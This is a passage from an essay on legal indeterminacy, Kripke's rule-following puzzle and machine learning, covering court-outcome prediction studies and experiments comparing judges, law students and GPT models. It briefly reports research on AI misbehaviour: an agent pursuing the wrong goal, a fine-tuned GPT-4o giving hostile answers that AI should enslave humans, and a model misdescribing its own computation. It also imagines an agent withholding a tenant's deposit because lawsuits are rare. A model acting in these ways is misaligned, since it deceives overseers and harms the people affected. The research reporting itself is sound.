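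Yablon uses the distinction to sort out a disagreement between Ronald Dworkin and the literary theorist Stanley Fish. Dworkin thought that each decision in a line of precedents narrows the freedom of later judges, while Fish thought that later judges remain just as free. Yablon compares the precedents to the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues with 10, so Dworkin is right about how people behave. But the series also fits the rule "add 2 until you reach 8, then add 151", which gives 159, so Fish is right in the Kripkean sense.

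Yablon does draw one practical lesson, against lawyers who think the drafters' intentions can settle a law's meaning. He argues that if the woman's own intentions don't settle what she meant by "plus", a legislature's intentions won't settle what a law means either. His distinction weakens this lesson, because evidence of what the drafters intended could still lead competent lawyers to the same answer, which is all that most defenders of original intent need.

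The main reply to the legal argument is that a doubt about every rule, including the rules of arithmetic, cannot show that law is especially uncertain. Jules Coleman and Leiter argued in 1993 that even if Kripke's skeptic is right, shared conventions can fix what words mean. They thought the argument changes the philosophical picture of how people follow rules, but people go on following them as before. Langille's *Revolution Without Foundation* (1988) goes further and argues that Wittgenstein's philosophy is opposed to this kind of skepticism.

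Other replies limit what either side can take from Wittgenstein. Bix, in *The Application (and Mis-Application) of Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations to Legal Theory*, points out that Wittgenstein's "rules" are broader and more basic than those legal theorists usually discuss. They include anything that guides people over an indefinite range of cases, such as the use of a color word. Bix thinks that the remarks on rule-following do not prove law indeterminate and are of limited help in proving it determinate. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues for a more limited indeterminacy that comes from vagueness. He argues that lawmakers cannot eliminate vague words, and that the resulting uncertainty is not trivial but affects only some of the law's requirements.

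Arulanantham accepts that Wittgenstein was no skeptic about arithmetic or everyday language, but doubts that his appeal to shared practice works for law. Wittgenstein observed that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and he thought this agreement was part of what makes correctness possible. Lawyers do argue over whether someone has followed a rule. If shared practice is what rules out quus, there may be nothing to rule out the losing side's reading when judges disagree.

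This is a good objection to anyone who argues directly from addition to constitutional law. But Arulanantham is concerned with court decisions and sets aside rules such as stop signs and page limits for briefs, on which people agree nearly as much as they do about sums. And when judges disagree about a case, their disagreement is enough to show that the case is doubtful, without the quus example.

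The realists' argument from conflicting legal methods, which Leiter calls "distinctively lawyerly", is much narrower than Kripke's. Kripke's skeptic can cast the same doubt on a filing made in November as on one made on December 31. A realist can explain that only the December 31 filing led to *United States v. Locke* because following the statute's wording and correcting its apparent slip gave different answers for that one day. No court would consider a rule like quus, so Oliphant's six rules about the broken engagement are a different kind of alternative, even if they look similar.

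### Three examples and three ways to continue

People who train machines have to take odd alternatives more seriously. As with the precedents to which Caputo compares training data, several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose a program receives three examples, in which the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 2, 4 and 6. Doubling fits them. So does the following formula, whatever number *c* stands for:

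f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The added part is zero when *x* is 1, 2 or 3. When *x* is 4, the formula gives 8 + 6*c*, which can be any number, depending on *c*. The table compares three ways to continue from the examples.

| Method | Outputs for 1, 2, 3 | Output for 4 | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the best straight line | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Copy the output of the nearest example | 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 6 |
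| Use the formula with c = −0.5 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | −232 |

None of these methods makes a mistake on the examples, so nobody could choose among them by checking the examples again. Researchers call a method's built-in tendency toward some functions over others its inductive bias. In a neural network, the kind of system behind language models, this bias comes from how the parts connect, the numbers they start with and the procedure that adjusts those numbers. In Kripke's puzzle, the woman could offer simplicity only as evidence of what she had meant, but a training procedure that favors simple functions produces them. Which functions count as simple depends on the procedure, and they may not be the ones a person finds simple.

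In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles well, so the error was not a general failure to learn the game. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the error much less common.

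### What the agent does and what it should do

In the game, as in Kripke's example, a finite record fits two rules and a new case separates them. But the researchers wanted to know what the agent would do, which they found out by moving the coin, while Kripke's skeptic already knows what the woman will answer and asks why that answer is right. The standard for the agent came from the researchers, who wanted it to get the coin. A skeptic could ask what they had meant by "coin", but they easily agreed that the agent had missed it.

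People also agree with one another about new cases more reliably than a machine agrees with people. A few simple sums are enough to show that a grocer can add, because people have similar brains and schooling, and those who agree on simple sums nearly always agree on the rest. A neural network has neither a human brain nor human schooling, so its good answers to simple cases are weaker evidence of how it will answer others. A language model trained on human writing probably picks up many human ways of continuing a pattern, but it may still not extend a particular set of examples as its developers expect.

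In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The training examples fitted both a narrow rule about writing flawed code and a broader one about harming people, and the model's answers partly followed the broader one. The effect almost disappeared when the training requests said that the flawed code was for a computer security class. The stated purpose narrowed what the model learned, much as a court's reasons can narrow a holding.

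Kripke's problem about mistakes has a practical version too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that assigned numbers to words, then a long list of those words. The models had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Models that made no errors on a single step still made them as the list grew. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, many models made more errors afterward. Possibly, a model trained to continue text also continues the mistakes in it, so its past answers help determine which rule it follows next. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one response, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models can probably do more. But an accurate model could still have learned the wrong rule, as the game-playing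 agent did.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can inspect a network's computation far more closely than a teacher can inspect a pupil's brain, so one might hope to find there the fact that Kripke's skeptic said was missing. Addition is one of the operations they have studied most. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues examined small networks that add as if on a clock face with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 is 11. Some of the networks in effect placed the two numbers on a circle and added their angles, while others produced the same sums by in effect finding the point midway between the numbers and working out the answer from there.

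There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers on such a clock, so a researcher can test them all. That leaves no untested pairs on which a version of quus could differ from plus. When a network has far more possible inputs, knowing its procedure can help a researcher predict its output for inputs nobody has tried. An engineer who found a branch that outputs 5 whenever a number reaches 57 could predict the network's answer to 68 + 57 before anyone tested it.

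Inspecting a model's internal workings can also correct its explanation of how it reached an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which did not match the computation they had traced.

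None of this answers Kripke's skeptic, who granted that we may know everything about the woman's mind and behavior and could grant the same about a network. Suppose one of the clock networks got three of its 3,481 sums wrong, and a researcher found the exact cause. She could describe the network as adding with a fault, or as faultlessly computing a function that differs from addition in three places. Both descriptions would fit everything inside the network. Kripke made this point about calculating machines, arguing that a malfunction counts as one only because of what the machine's designer intended.

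For most purposes, though, a developer knows what rule she wanted and needs to find out which one the system learned. Suppose an agent learned the deadline in *Locke* only from accepted filings, the latest dated December 20. Both "before December 31" and "on or before December 31" would fit those filings. An engineer could look for the cutoff inside the network or, more easily, ask the agent whether a filing on December 31 would be on time. To find out whether the agent had the right cutoff, she would have to turn to the statute, and the judges in *Locke* disagreed about what it meant.

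## Predicting court decisions from the facts

An engineer can find out which rule a network has learned by giving it new inputs and looking at the outputs. Researchers can't experiment so freely on a sitting court, but they can fit a program to some of its past cases and check whether it predicts the outcomes of the others. If judges respond mainly to facts, as the realists claimed, a program given the facts but not the law should often predict who won.

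### 584 judgments from Strasbourg

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, tried this with the Strasbourg court, which hears complaints against European states. They collected 250 cases about torture and inhuman treatment, 80 about fair trials, and 254 about private and family life. They chose the cases in each group so that the court had found a violation in half of them, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

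The court's judgments follow a standard layout, so the researchers could test each part separately. "Circumstances" describes what happened to the applicant, and "Procedure" describes how the case reached the court. "Relevant law" contains mostly national legislation, and "Law" contains the parties' legal arguments and the court's own reasons. The researchers left out the section that gives the result.

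Their program did not read the text in any ordinary sense. It counted how often each of 2,000 common words and short phrases appeared, and gave each one a weight, positive if it was typical of violations and negative if it was typical of the other cases. With *f* for a phrase's frequency, *w* for its weight and *b* for a constant, the score of a case is

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀₀*f*₂₀₀₀ + *b*

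and the program predicts a violation when the score is above zero. The researchers let it set the weights on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had served as a test. They also tried replacing the phrases with thirty "topics", groups of phrases that tend to turn up in the same cases.

| Text given to the program | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
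| Circumstances | 76% |
| Procedure | 73% |
| Relevant law | 73% |
| Law | 62% |
| Topics | 78% |
| Circumstances and topics together | 79% |

Because "Circumstances" predicted decisions better than "Law", Aletras and colleagues saw some support for the realist idea that judges in hard cases are "primarily responsive to non-legal, rather than to legal, reasons". They granted that a sophisticated formalist could read the results differently. They also pointed to the selection effect. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave only 891 judgments on the merits, so the cases they studied may be mostly ones in which the law left the outcome open.

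The low score for "Law" is weaker evidence than even they allow. The court's own reasons usually make the result obvious, so a person who read that section would hardly ever guess wrong. The program did badly at least partly because it often had nothing to read, since 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. If a missing section gave no clue to the outcome, a program that got every other case right and tossed a coin for these would have scored only about 69 percent. (Aletras and colleagues explain that the section is missing when the court finds a complaint inadmissible. But only 292 of the cases were non-violations, so at least 68 of the missing sections belonged to cases that the applicant won.)

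The other scores also show little advantage for facts over law. "Relevant law" and "Procedure" both came within three points of "Circumstances". "Procedure" contains little more than who the applicant was, where they came from and what happened in the national courts, so the program may partly have learned which countries tend to lose.

The topics are more interesting for a realist because some of them look like situation types. The court tended to find a violation in cases about states that failed to carry out their own courts' judgments, and tended not to in cases about long prison sentences. The program found these patterns without any legal training, but they match well-known trends in the court's case law, so a judge following precedent would produce them too.

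### Who writes the facts?

The main objection to the study is that the court writes the "Circumstances" section itself, after it has decided the case. A judge who knows the result may leave out facts that no longer matter and dwell on those that support the ruling. Aletras and colleagues had no access to the parties' own documents, so they used the judgments as a stand-in. They argued that the court takes its facts mostly from national judgments, that it has to sound impartial, and that its account of the facts is seldom disputed. These points don't rule out a subtler slant in the wording.

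The wording of a judgment can also reveal the result regardless of the facts. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) gives an example from France's highest civil court, which typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it allows one. Programs trained on the court's judgments have scored as high as 98.6 percent, possibly by relying on such phrases.

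In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues tested how much predictions depend on when the text was written. Before judging a case, the Strasbourg court often sends the government a summary of the applicant's story with some questions, sometimes years ahead. The researchers matched these early documents to the later rulings and trained three programs twice on the same cases, once with the early documents and once with the facts in the final judgments. They then tested the programs on the following year's rulings. They also reported that the 2016 data still contained some court arguments that referred to the outcome, which would have made the scores too high.

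The table shows the best program's accuracy each time. The second column gives the score for predicting a violation in every case, which follows from the number of violations each year.

| Year of ruling | Always "violation" | Early documents | Facts in the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 68% | 87% |
| 2019 | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| 2020 | 67% | 65% | 62% |

In tests on 2018 and 2019, most of the programs' apparent skill disappeared when they were limited to documents written before the ruling. The drop was similar for 2016 and 2017. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for an explanation of the strange 2020 results but found none.

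They checked whether predictions from the judgments were more accurate only because the judgments were longer. Cutting the facts to the length of the early documents made little difference, which they took as a sign that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. That may be right, but the early documents contain only the applicant's side. By the time of the judgment, the court has heard from the government and may know things that would change anyone's prediction. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to add the government's written reply to the early documents and measure how much of the gap it closed.

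Neither explanation would have surprised Jerome Frank, the fact skeptic. He thought a court's findings of fact were the hardest part of a case to foresee, and a program that starts from the court's finished account of the facts skips that part.

### Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

American political scientists had been forecasting rulings for much longer, using information available before the decision. In 2004 Theodore Ruger and colleagues published the results of a contest in which a statistical model and legal experts forecast pending Supreme Court cases. The model got 75 percent right and the experts 59 percent, figures that Legal Futures' *The robot judge* also gives. In 2017 Daniel Katz and colleagues reported about 70 percent accuracy on some 28,000 cases.

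These figures should be compared with simple baselines, because the Supreme Court mostly takes cases in which it sees something to correct. According to Zambrano, always predicting a win for the petitioner, the side that asked the Court to hear the case, would be right nearly 68 percent of the time, and always predicting a reversal would be right 63 percent of the time. If the term Ruger's model covered was typical, the model beat the first rule by about seven points, while Ruger's experts did worse than that rule. Katz's model beat the second rule by about seven points.

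Neither model used much information about what had happened to the parties. Ruger's used a few features of each case, such as which lower court it came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and applied a separate decision tree for each justice. Its success shows that the justices voted in regular ways, but not that they were responding to the facts in the sense Llewellyn or Radin meant.

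### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano's own study tests whether knowing which judge will decide a case helps predict the decision. It uses 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases in which French appeal courts decided where a child should live after the parents separated. Zambrano chose this subject because the law gives judges so much discretion. The French Civil Code allows a child to live with either parent or alternate between them, and it lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes, without specifying their weight.

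Thirteen presiding judges had more than 300 rulings each. Zambrano trained a separate "specialist" model on each judge's rulings and one "generalist" model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. Profiling judges by name is a crime in France, so the judges appear under code names such as Anatole and Orillon. A language model, Llama 3.3, read each judgment and filled in a form with about thirty entries, including what each parent requested, any history of abuse, and who lived near the school. Simpler statistical models then predicted the outcome from the form.

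About two thirds of the children went to live with their mothers. Zambrano scored the three outcomes separately and averaged the scores so that a program would not be rewarded for always predicting "mother". Such a program would score about 27 out of 100.

With one statistical method, the random forest, all thirteen specialists beat the generalist on their own judge's cases. With each of the two other methods, nine of the thirteen did. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable individual patterns and that the results support realism.

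The size of the difference matters for the dispute between Frank and Llewellyn. On average across Zambrano's random forest figures, the specialists scored about 85 on their own judges' cases, and the generalist scored about 79 on the same cases. So a model trained on none of a judge's rulings could predict them nearly as well as one trained on nothing else. The specialists also averaged about 78 on the large mixed group of judges. The model trained on "Dacrons", who sat in Caen, even did slightly better on the cases of "Gargote", in Lyon, than Gargote's own model did. Most of what the programs learned was common to the judges, as Llewellyn would have expected, and training on the individual judge added perhaps six points.

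Even those six points may overstate the specialists' advantage. The test sets were small, from 62 to 165 rulings for each judge. One specialist's score rose from 76 to 86 on the same hundred rulings when Zambrano changed the mix of outcomes in its training data. Siblings cause another problem, because each child counts as a separate ruling. Each test set is almost exactly a fifth of a judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by child, not by family. If so, a specialist could have been trained on one child's case and tested on a sibling's, which had nearly the same facts and usually the same result. The generalist did not have this advantage on that judge's cases. Judges also work in particular cities, so a judge's apparent habits may partly reflect the local court or the families who live there.

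The remaining difference supports Frank's view less than it might seem. He thought the judge's personality made decisions hard to predict, but here a judge's record, if it helped at all, made them easier to predict. Llewellyn had listed the "known bench" among his steadying factors for that reason.

The study also gives formalists some support. The most useful entries on the form were the parents' requests and the child's wishes. Without them, the generalist's score fell from 79 to 61 in one test. French civil procedure forbids a judge to go beyond what the parties ask for, so a legal rule makes the requests relevant. Information about abuse, neglect and similar problems hardly affected the scores, which Zambrano sees as a gap between what matters legally and what predicts the outcome. But the form recorded abuse by the father in only about 7 percent of rulings and by the mother in 2 percent,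 so abuse could decide every case in which it occurs and still have little effect on the overall score.

Zambrano reports two other results about judges' identities. In 2020 Medvedeva and two colleagues predicted Strasbourg rulings with 65 percent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. The surnames also reveal which country is being sued, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the case, so the result is weaker evidence for Frank than it first appears. In a 2025 study of asylum decisions, Claire Barale and colleagues found that the judge's identity predicted outcomes better than the legal explanations did. Their model did best on six judges they had chosen for granting asylum unusually often or unusually rarely, and choosing judges that way almost guaranteed the better result.

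### Language models as forecasters

Modern language models should be better at predicting decisions than programs that count phrases, but they are harder to test fairly. Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, trained two small Llama models on 3,752 judgments from Saudi commercial courts and tested them on 538 more. Training greatly improved their scores, but the models received the court's reasons along with the facts, so their task was closer to writing the last paragraph of a judgment than to forecasting it. The scores also measured mainly how closely the model's text resembled the real ruling, so text that ordered the right company to pay the wrong amount could have scored well.

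A large model may also predict a ruling correctly from memory, if its training text included the judgment or news about it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) dealt with a similar problem by giving models situations unlikely to be in their training text and comparing the answers with those of ordinary people. This works for questions about what people find reasonable, but an invented lawsuit has no real ruling to compare with.

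The cleanest test of whether a model can predict court decisions is to record its forecasts while the cases are still pending. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a public website that does this for the European Court of Human Rights. The site bases its forecasts on the court's early documents and later shows each one beside the actual decision. Researchers could run a current language model on the same pending cases, with and without the relevant precedents, and compare its forecasts with the eventual decisions.

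### What an accurate forecast would prove

Suppose a program correctly predicted the outcomes of 95 percent of pending cases from the facts alone. That would be consistent with formalism, because legal rules attach results to facts. If judges just applied the speed limit, a program given only the drivers' speeds could predict every fine, because it could have learned the rule from past fines without the text.

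Predictive accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the law was indeterminate. Doctrine had often left open the appeals that Llewellyn considered reckonable, or predictable, and the trials that Frank considered unpredictable could involve clear rules.

Testing realism against formalism requires facts that no applicable rule makes relevant. Llewellyn's cases about rejected shipments would make a good test. One program would predict the decisions using only the facts that matter under the waiver rule, which are what the buyer objected to and when. A second program would also get the change in the market price since the contract. If the second program predicted new cases clearly better, something other than the rule probably influenced the decisions. If the price did not improve the predictions, a formalist explanation would be more plausible, at least for those cases.

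A change in the law would allow another test. If judges decided on the facts alone, a program trained on older cases should still predict well after a legislature changes the rule. If its accuracy falls sharply only in the cases that the new rule treats differently, the judges were paying attention to the rule. The 2016 study included neither test.

A weakness of both tests is that an irrelevant fact may be correlated with a relevant one. For example, buyers may inspect goods more carefully when prices fall, and so find more real defects. Randomized experiments avoid this by changing one fact and keeping the rest the same. It can also be unclear which facts are irrelevant. When a judge has to decide what is best for a child, almost anything about the family could properly count. Zambrano's design partly avoids this second problem, because no rule makes the judge's identity relevant. Still,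 a formalist could answer that differences between judges are to be expected when a law deliberately leaves the choice to them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these studies grade a program against what a court decided, but many disputes end before the relevant court rules, because the parties settle or the loser decides not to appeal. Steging and Zbiegień call this label indeterminacy, meaning that nobody can know what the outcome would have been if the case had gone on. It differs from legal indeterminacy, where the law itself leaves the answer open. A settled case may have had only one legally defensible answer, and a supreme court may have ruled on a case that had several.

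To see how much this matters, the researchers treated rulings by Strasbourg's Grand Chamber as the correct answers. For cases that went no further than a seven-judge Chamber, they tried nine ways of handling the missing ruling. The usual method is to accept the Chamber's decision. Another counts a case as a violation if even one judge voted that way, and another counts it as a non-violation if even one judge voted against. A case decided four to three therefore gets opposite labels under the last two methods. Other methods record it as four sevenths of a violation or leave it out because the judges disagreed.

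They trained a language model on each version and compared its answers with later Grand Chamber rulings, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The usual method, accepting the Chamber's decisions, scored −0.05, although the same models had some success predicting Chamber rulings. Training only on the Grand Chamber's own cases, just 116 in each training set, gave 0.19, or 0.23 after an adjustment for how unusual those cases are. These differences are uncertain because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied widely between runs. Anyone who builds a forecaster has to choose whose rulings it should forecast, because the judgments don't determine that choice.

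### An AI that treats the law as a forecast

A developer could take Holmes's remark about prophecies literally and build an agent that checks each planned action by estimating how a court would rule on it. Such an agent could learn some distinctions that statutes omit, such as the one between a baker who sells her shop and an assistant who leaves it. It would also help a lawyer whose client is deciding whether to settle.

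But the developer would have to word the question carefully. Suppose an agent manages deposits for a landlord, and the law plainly requires the landlord to return a certain tenant's money. Tenants in that position sue one time in fifty, and those who sue nearly always win. If the agent estimates the chance that a court will order the landlord to pay, it gets about 2 percent and keeps the money. If it estimates the chance that a court would order payment if the tenant sued, it gets nearly 100 percent and returns the money. The second question is much closer to what people mean when they ask what the law requires, but the evidence for answering it comes only from tenants who did sue, and they may have had stronger cases than the rest.

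The answer to that question could still depend on who was going to decide. An agent that had learned the habits of thirteen judges might treat the same action as lawful in Lyon and unlawful in Caen. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, warns that forecasts like those of JURI SAYS may encourage lawyers to plan around things other than the legal merits. An agent that chose its actions by such forecasts would do the same, with no lawyer there to notice. The forecast would not help a judge either because, as Hart argued, predicting her own ruling gives her no reason to make it.

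Courts might use forecasts more modestly, to decide which cases to hear first. Aletras and colleagues suggested that the Strasbourg court could give priority to likely violations. In the 2019 results from early documents, 69 percent of the cases that the most accurate program labeled as violations were violations, compared with 58 percent of all the cases. The program missed almost a quarter of the actual violations. Had the court used the program to set priorities, the applicants in those missed cases would have waited longer because of how their complaints were worded. Medvedeva and colleagues oppose using models like theirs to make decisions in court, partly because the models can't deal with new legal developments. There are no rulings yet on a statute that takes effect tomorrow, so an agent that knew the law only as a forecast would have to rely on older cases decided under a different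 rule.

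## The same lawsuit put to judges, students and language models

In a randomized experiment on judging, researchers give different judges the same case with one fact changed. Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, has persuaded several hundred judges to take part in such experiments, though Zambrano thought them impractical because judges tend to take offense at the suggestion that they rule inconsistently. Researchers have since given the same cases to law students and language models.

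### Two generals and two precedents

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 US federal judges each had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had been the top general of a country bordering Bosnia. He had supplied an allied armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. On appeal he argued that the law required help "specifically directed" at a crime, not just at a war effort. The prosecution agreed that his help was not specifically directed, so the judges only had to decide whether the law required specific direction. The tribunal's statute punished aiding and abetting without defining it.

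The researchers gave some judges an earlier decision that defined aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime, which helped the defense, and gave the others one that expressly rejected this requirement. Neither decision was strictly binding. The facts of both differed materially from those of the case before the judges, and the first decision mentioned the requirement only in passing.

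The defendant also came in two versions. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who told the trial court he was sorry only that the war had not killed more of Serbia's enemies. Remorse can affect a sentence, but no rule makes it relevant to guilt, so on that question it was an extra-legal factor.

Surveyed law professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction, counted from Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* (2016).

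| Defendant | Precedent for the defense | Precedent for the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Both | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 87 percent of the time and Horvat's 41 percent of the time, a gap of about 45 points. Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, because their written reasons argue for the opposite result. Correcting their votes reduces the gap to 40 points, and chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in fifty. The precedent made almost no difference in this sample, but that finding is much less certain, because the researchers could have missed an effect of 25 points.

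Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics. This is right except for one judge who, in upholding Horvat's conviction, dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". The others who gave reasons wrote about the precedent, the statute, policy and what the general knew.

In their reasons, the judges also used the strict and loose methods that Llewellyn described. Nine judges discussed the precedent that helped the defense, and seven of them declined to follow it, mostly because they considered the crucial words a dictum or thought the defense had taken them out of context. Eleven discussed the precedent that helped the prosecution, and eight followed it. One of the eight admitted that its crucial words were also a dictum, but wrote that "this dicta should be transformed into decisional law". The three who declined all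 had the sympathetic defendant. These numbers are very small, but a reader of any one opinion would have had no reason to suspect that the defendant's character mattered.

It is less clear what the judges were reacting to. The two versions differed not only in remorse but also in the man's nationality and the town his allies besieged, which was Sarajevo for Vuković and Mostar for Horvat. Most of the American judges said afterwards that they recognized names and places, so some may have remembered news reports about Serb forces shelling Sarajevo. That would still be an extra-legal influence, but a different one from dislike of an unrepentant man.

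### 299 judges in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. Their 299 judges include 29 of the Americans. (The published version, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), covers the same data.)

Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent. They had based the experiment on a real case, in which the tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić in 2013 because his help was not specifically directed at crimes. They changed the names and places in that decision and gave it to some judges as an earlier case. The facts were deliberately the same, so no judge could distinguish the two cases.

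Even this precedent had little visible effect. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who received the precedent for the prosecution, and for the weaker defense precedent the difference was five points. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The nine-point gap between the two defendants could also be due to chance, though that is less likely. That gap is an average that includes the American judges. In the other six countries it was probably only about six points, so the huge effect found in 2016 did not recur there.

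After ruling, the judges chose a prison sentence, and the instructions gave 10, 25 or 40 years as an example answer. This example had the clearest effect, as judges who saw a higher number tended to choose a longer sentence.

Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent influences judges little more than sympathy does, if at all, but their margin of error allows for a larger effect. About 84 percent of judges upheld the conviction when the precedent favored the prosecution. At the upper end of the margin, the disguised acquittal would have lowered that figure to about 57 percent, which most lawyers would consider a substantial effect. The judges upheld 81 percent of the convictions overall, perhaps because the crimes were so grave, and this left less room for other factors to affect the outcome. The researchers also analyzed Chinese judges separately and found that they did respond to precedent.

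The researchers accept that precedent plainly decides some real cases. After the US Supreme Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court followed the ruling, including courts that had previously decided the other way. They agreed on what it stood for, and a higher court would have reversed any that ignored it. The judges in the experiment had to interpret an earlier decision of their own imaginary court, and nobody would review their answers. They had some of Llewellyn's steadying factors, such as legal training, agreed facts and briefs from both sides, but they decided alone and published nothing under their names.

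### A car accident and two ways to choose the law

In Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), 61 federal judges spent up to 50 minutes on a case about an ordinary car accident. A passenger sued the driver. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state. The court had to choose which state's law to apply, and that choice could determine whether damages were capped.

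In half of the versions, the lawsuit was in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, which has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They also varied which of the two was more sympathetic.

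Judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Many awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a blog summary, add that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule instead. They found some bias toward plaintiffs but no bias toward the more sympathetic party. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported weak evidence that the law matters and stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. In the published abstract, they describe the evidence for both claims as weak at best.

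The effect of sympathy dominated the first experiment, shrank in the second and disappeared in the third. The recurring result was that the law influenced judges less than the researchers expected. A fact skeptic like Frank might have appreciated that sympathy's influence proved about as hard to establish as the law's.

Other experimental evidence is more favorable to legal training. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. Like the public, the judges were politically divided over questions such as climate change and legalizing marijuana. Their training and experience seemed to protect them from political bias on tasks that required legal reasoning, but not on other tasks. Llewellyn counted "law-conditioned officials" among his steadying factors for much the same reason. Judges may have learned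 to guard against political loyalty better than against sympathy for a litigant.

### Students and GPT-4o follow the precedent

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the general's appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant, the opposite of what was found with the judges. The students also went through the documents in a different order and gave different kinds of reasons.

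Lack of time therefore can't be the whole reason the American judges gave the precedent so little weight, although one judge complained that the outcome "could have been completely different" with a normal schedule. Law school may be part of the explanation, since exams reward students for finding and applying the authority. Age may also have contributed. About three quarters of the American judges were over 55, so they had been adults during the Bosnian war, which most of the students would hardly have remembered.

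Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, so the model behaved like the students. Posner and Saran then tried different prompts to make it decide more like the judges. The first version of their paper reported "little success", and a later version reported none.

They describe GPT-4o as a formalist judge and write that it followed the law more accurately than the human judges did. They explain, in a passage that Norton (2025) quotes, that "formalist" here means following precedent. This is narrower than what the realists' opponents understood by formalism. Neither precedent was binding, so a judge could apply legal method faithfully and still decline to follow it. A model whose answer depends on which precedent it receives is responding to legal material, but it isn't necessarily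 getting the law right. The real tribunal's judges disagreed about the law too. Less than a year after its appeals chamber acquitted Perišić, another panel of the chamber rejected the reasoning behind the acquittal.

### What "100 percent correct" means

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the car accident to GPT-5. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the model reached the legally correct result every time. The 61 judges had done so 52 percent of the time. A passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News adds that GPT-5 complied equally under the rule and the standard, while the judges complied more often under the rule, though that difference could be due to chance. (An overall figure of 52 percent is lower than one would expect from 77 percent under the rule, so the two papers may have scored the judges differently.)

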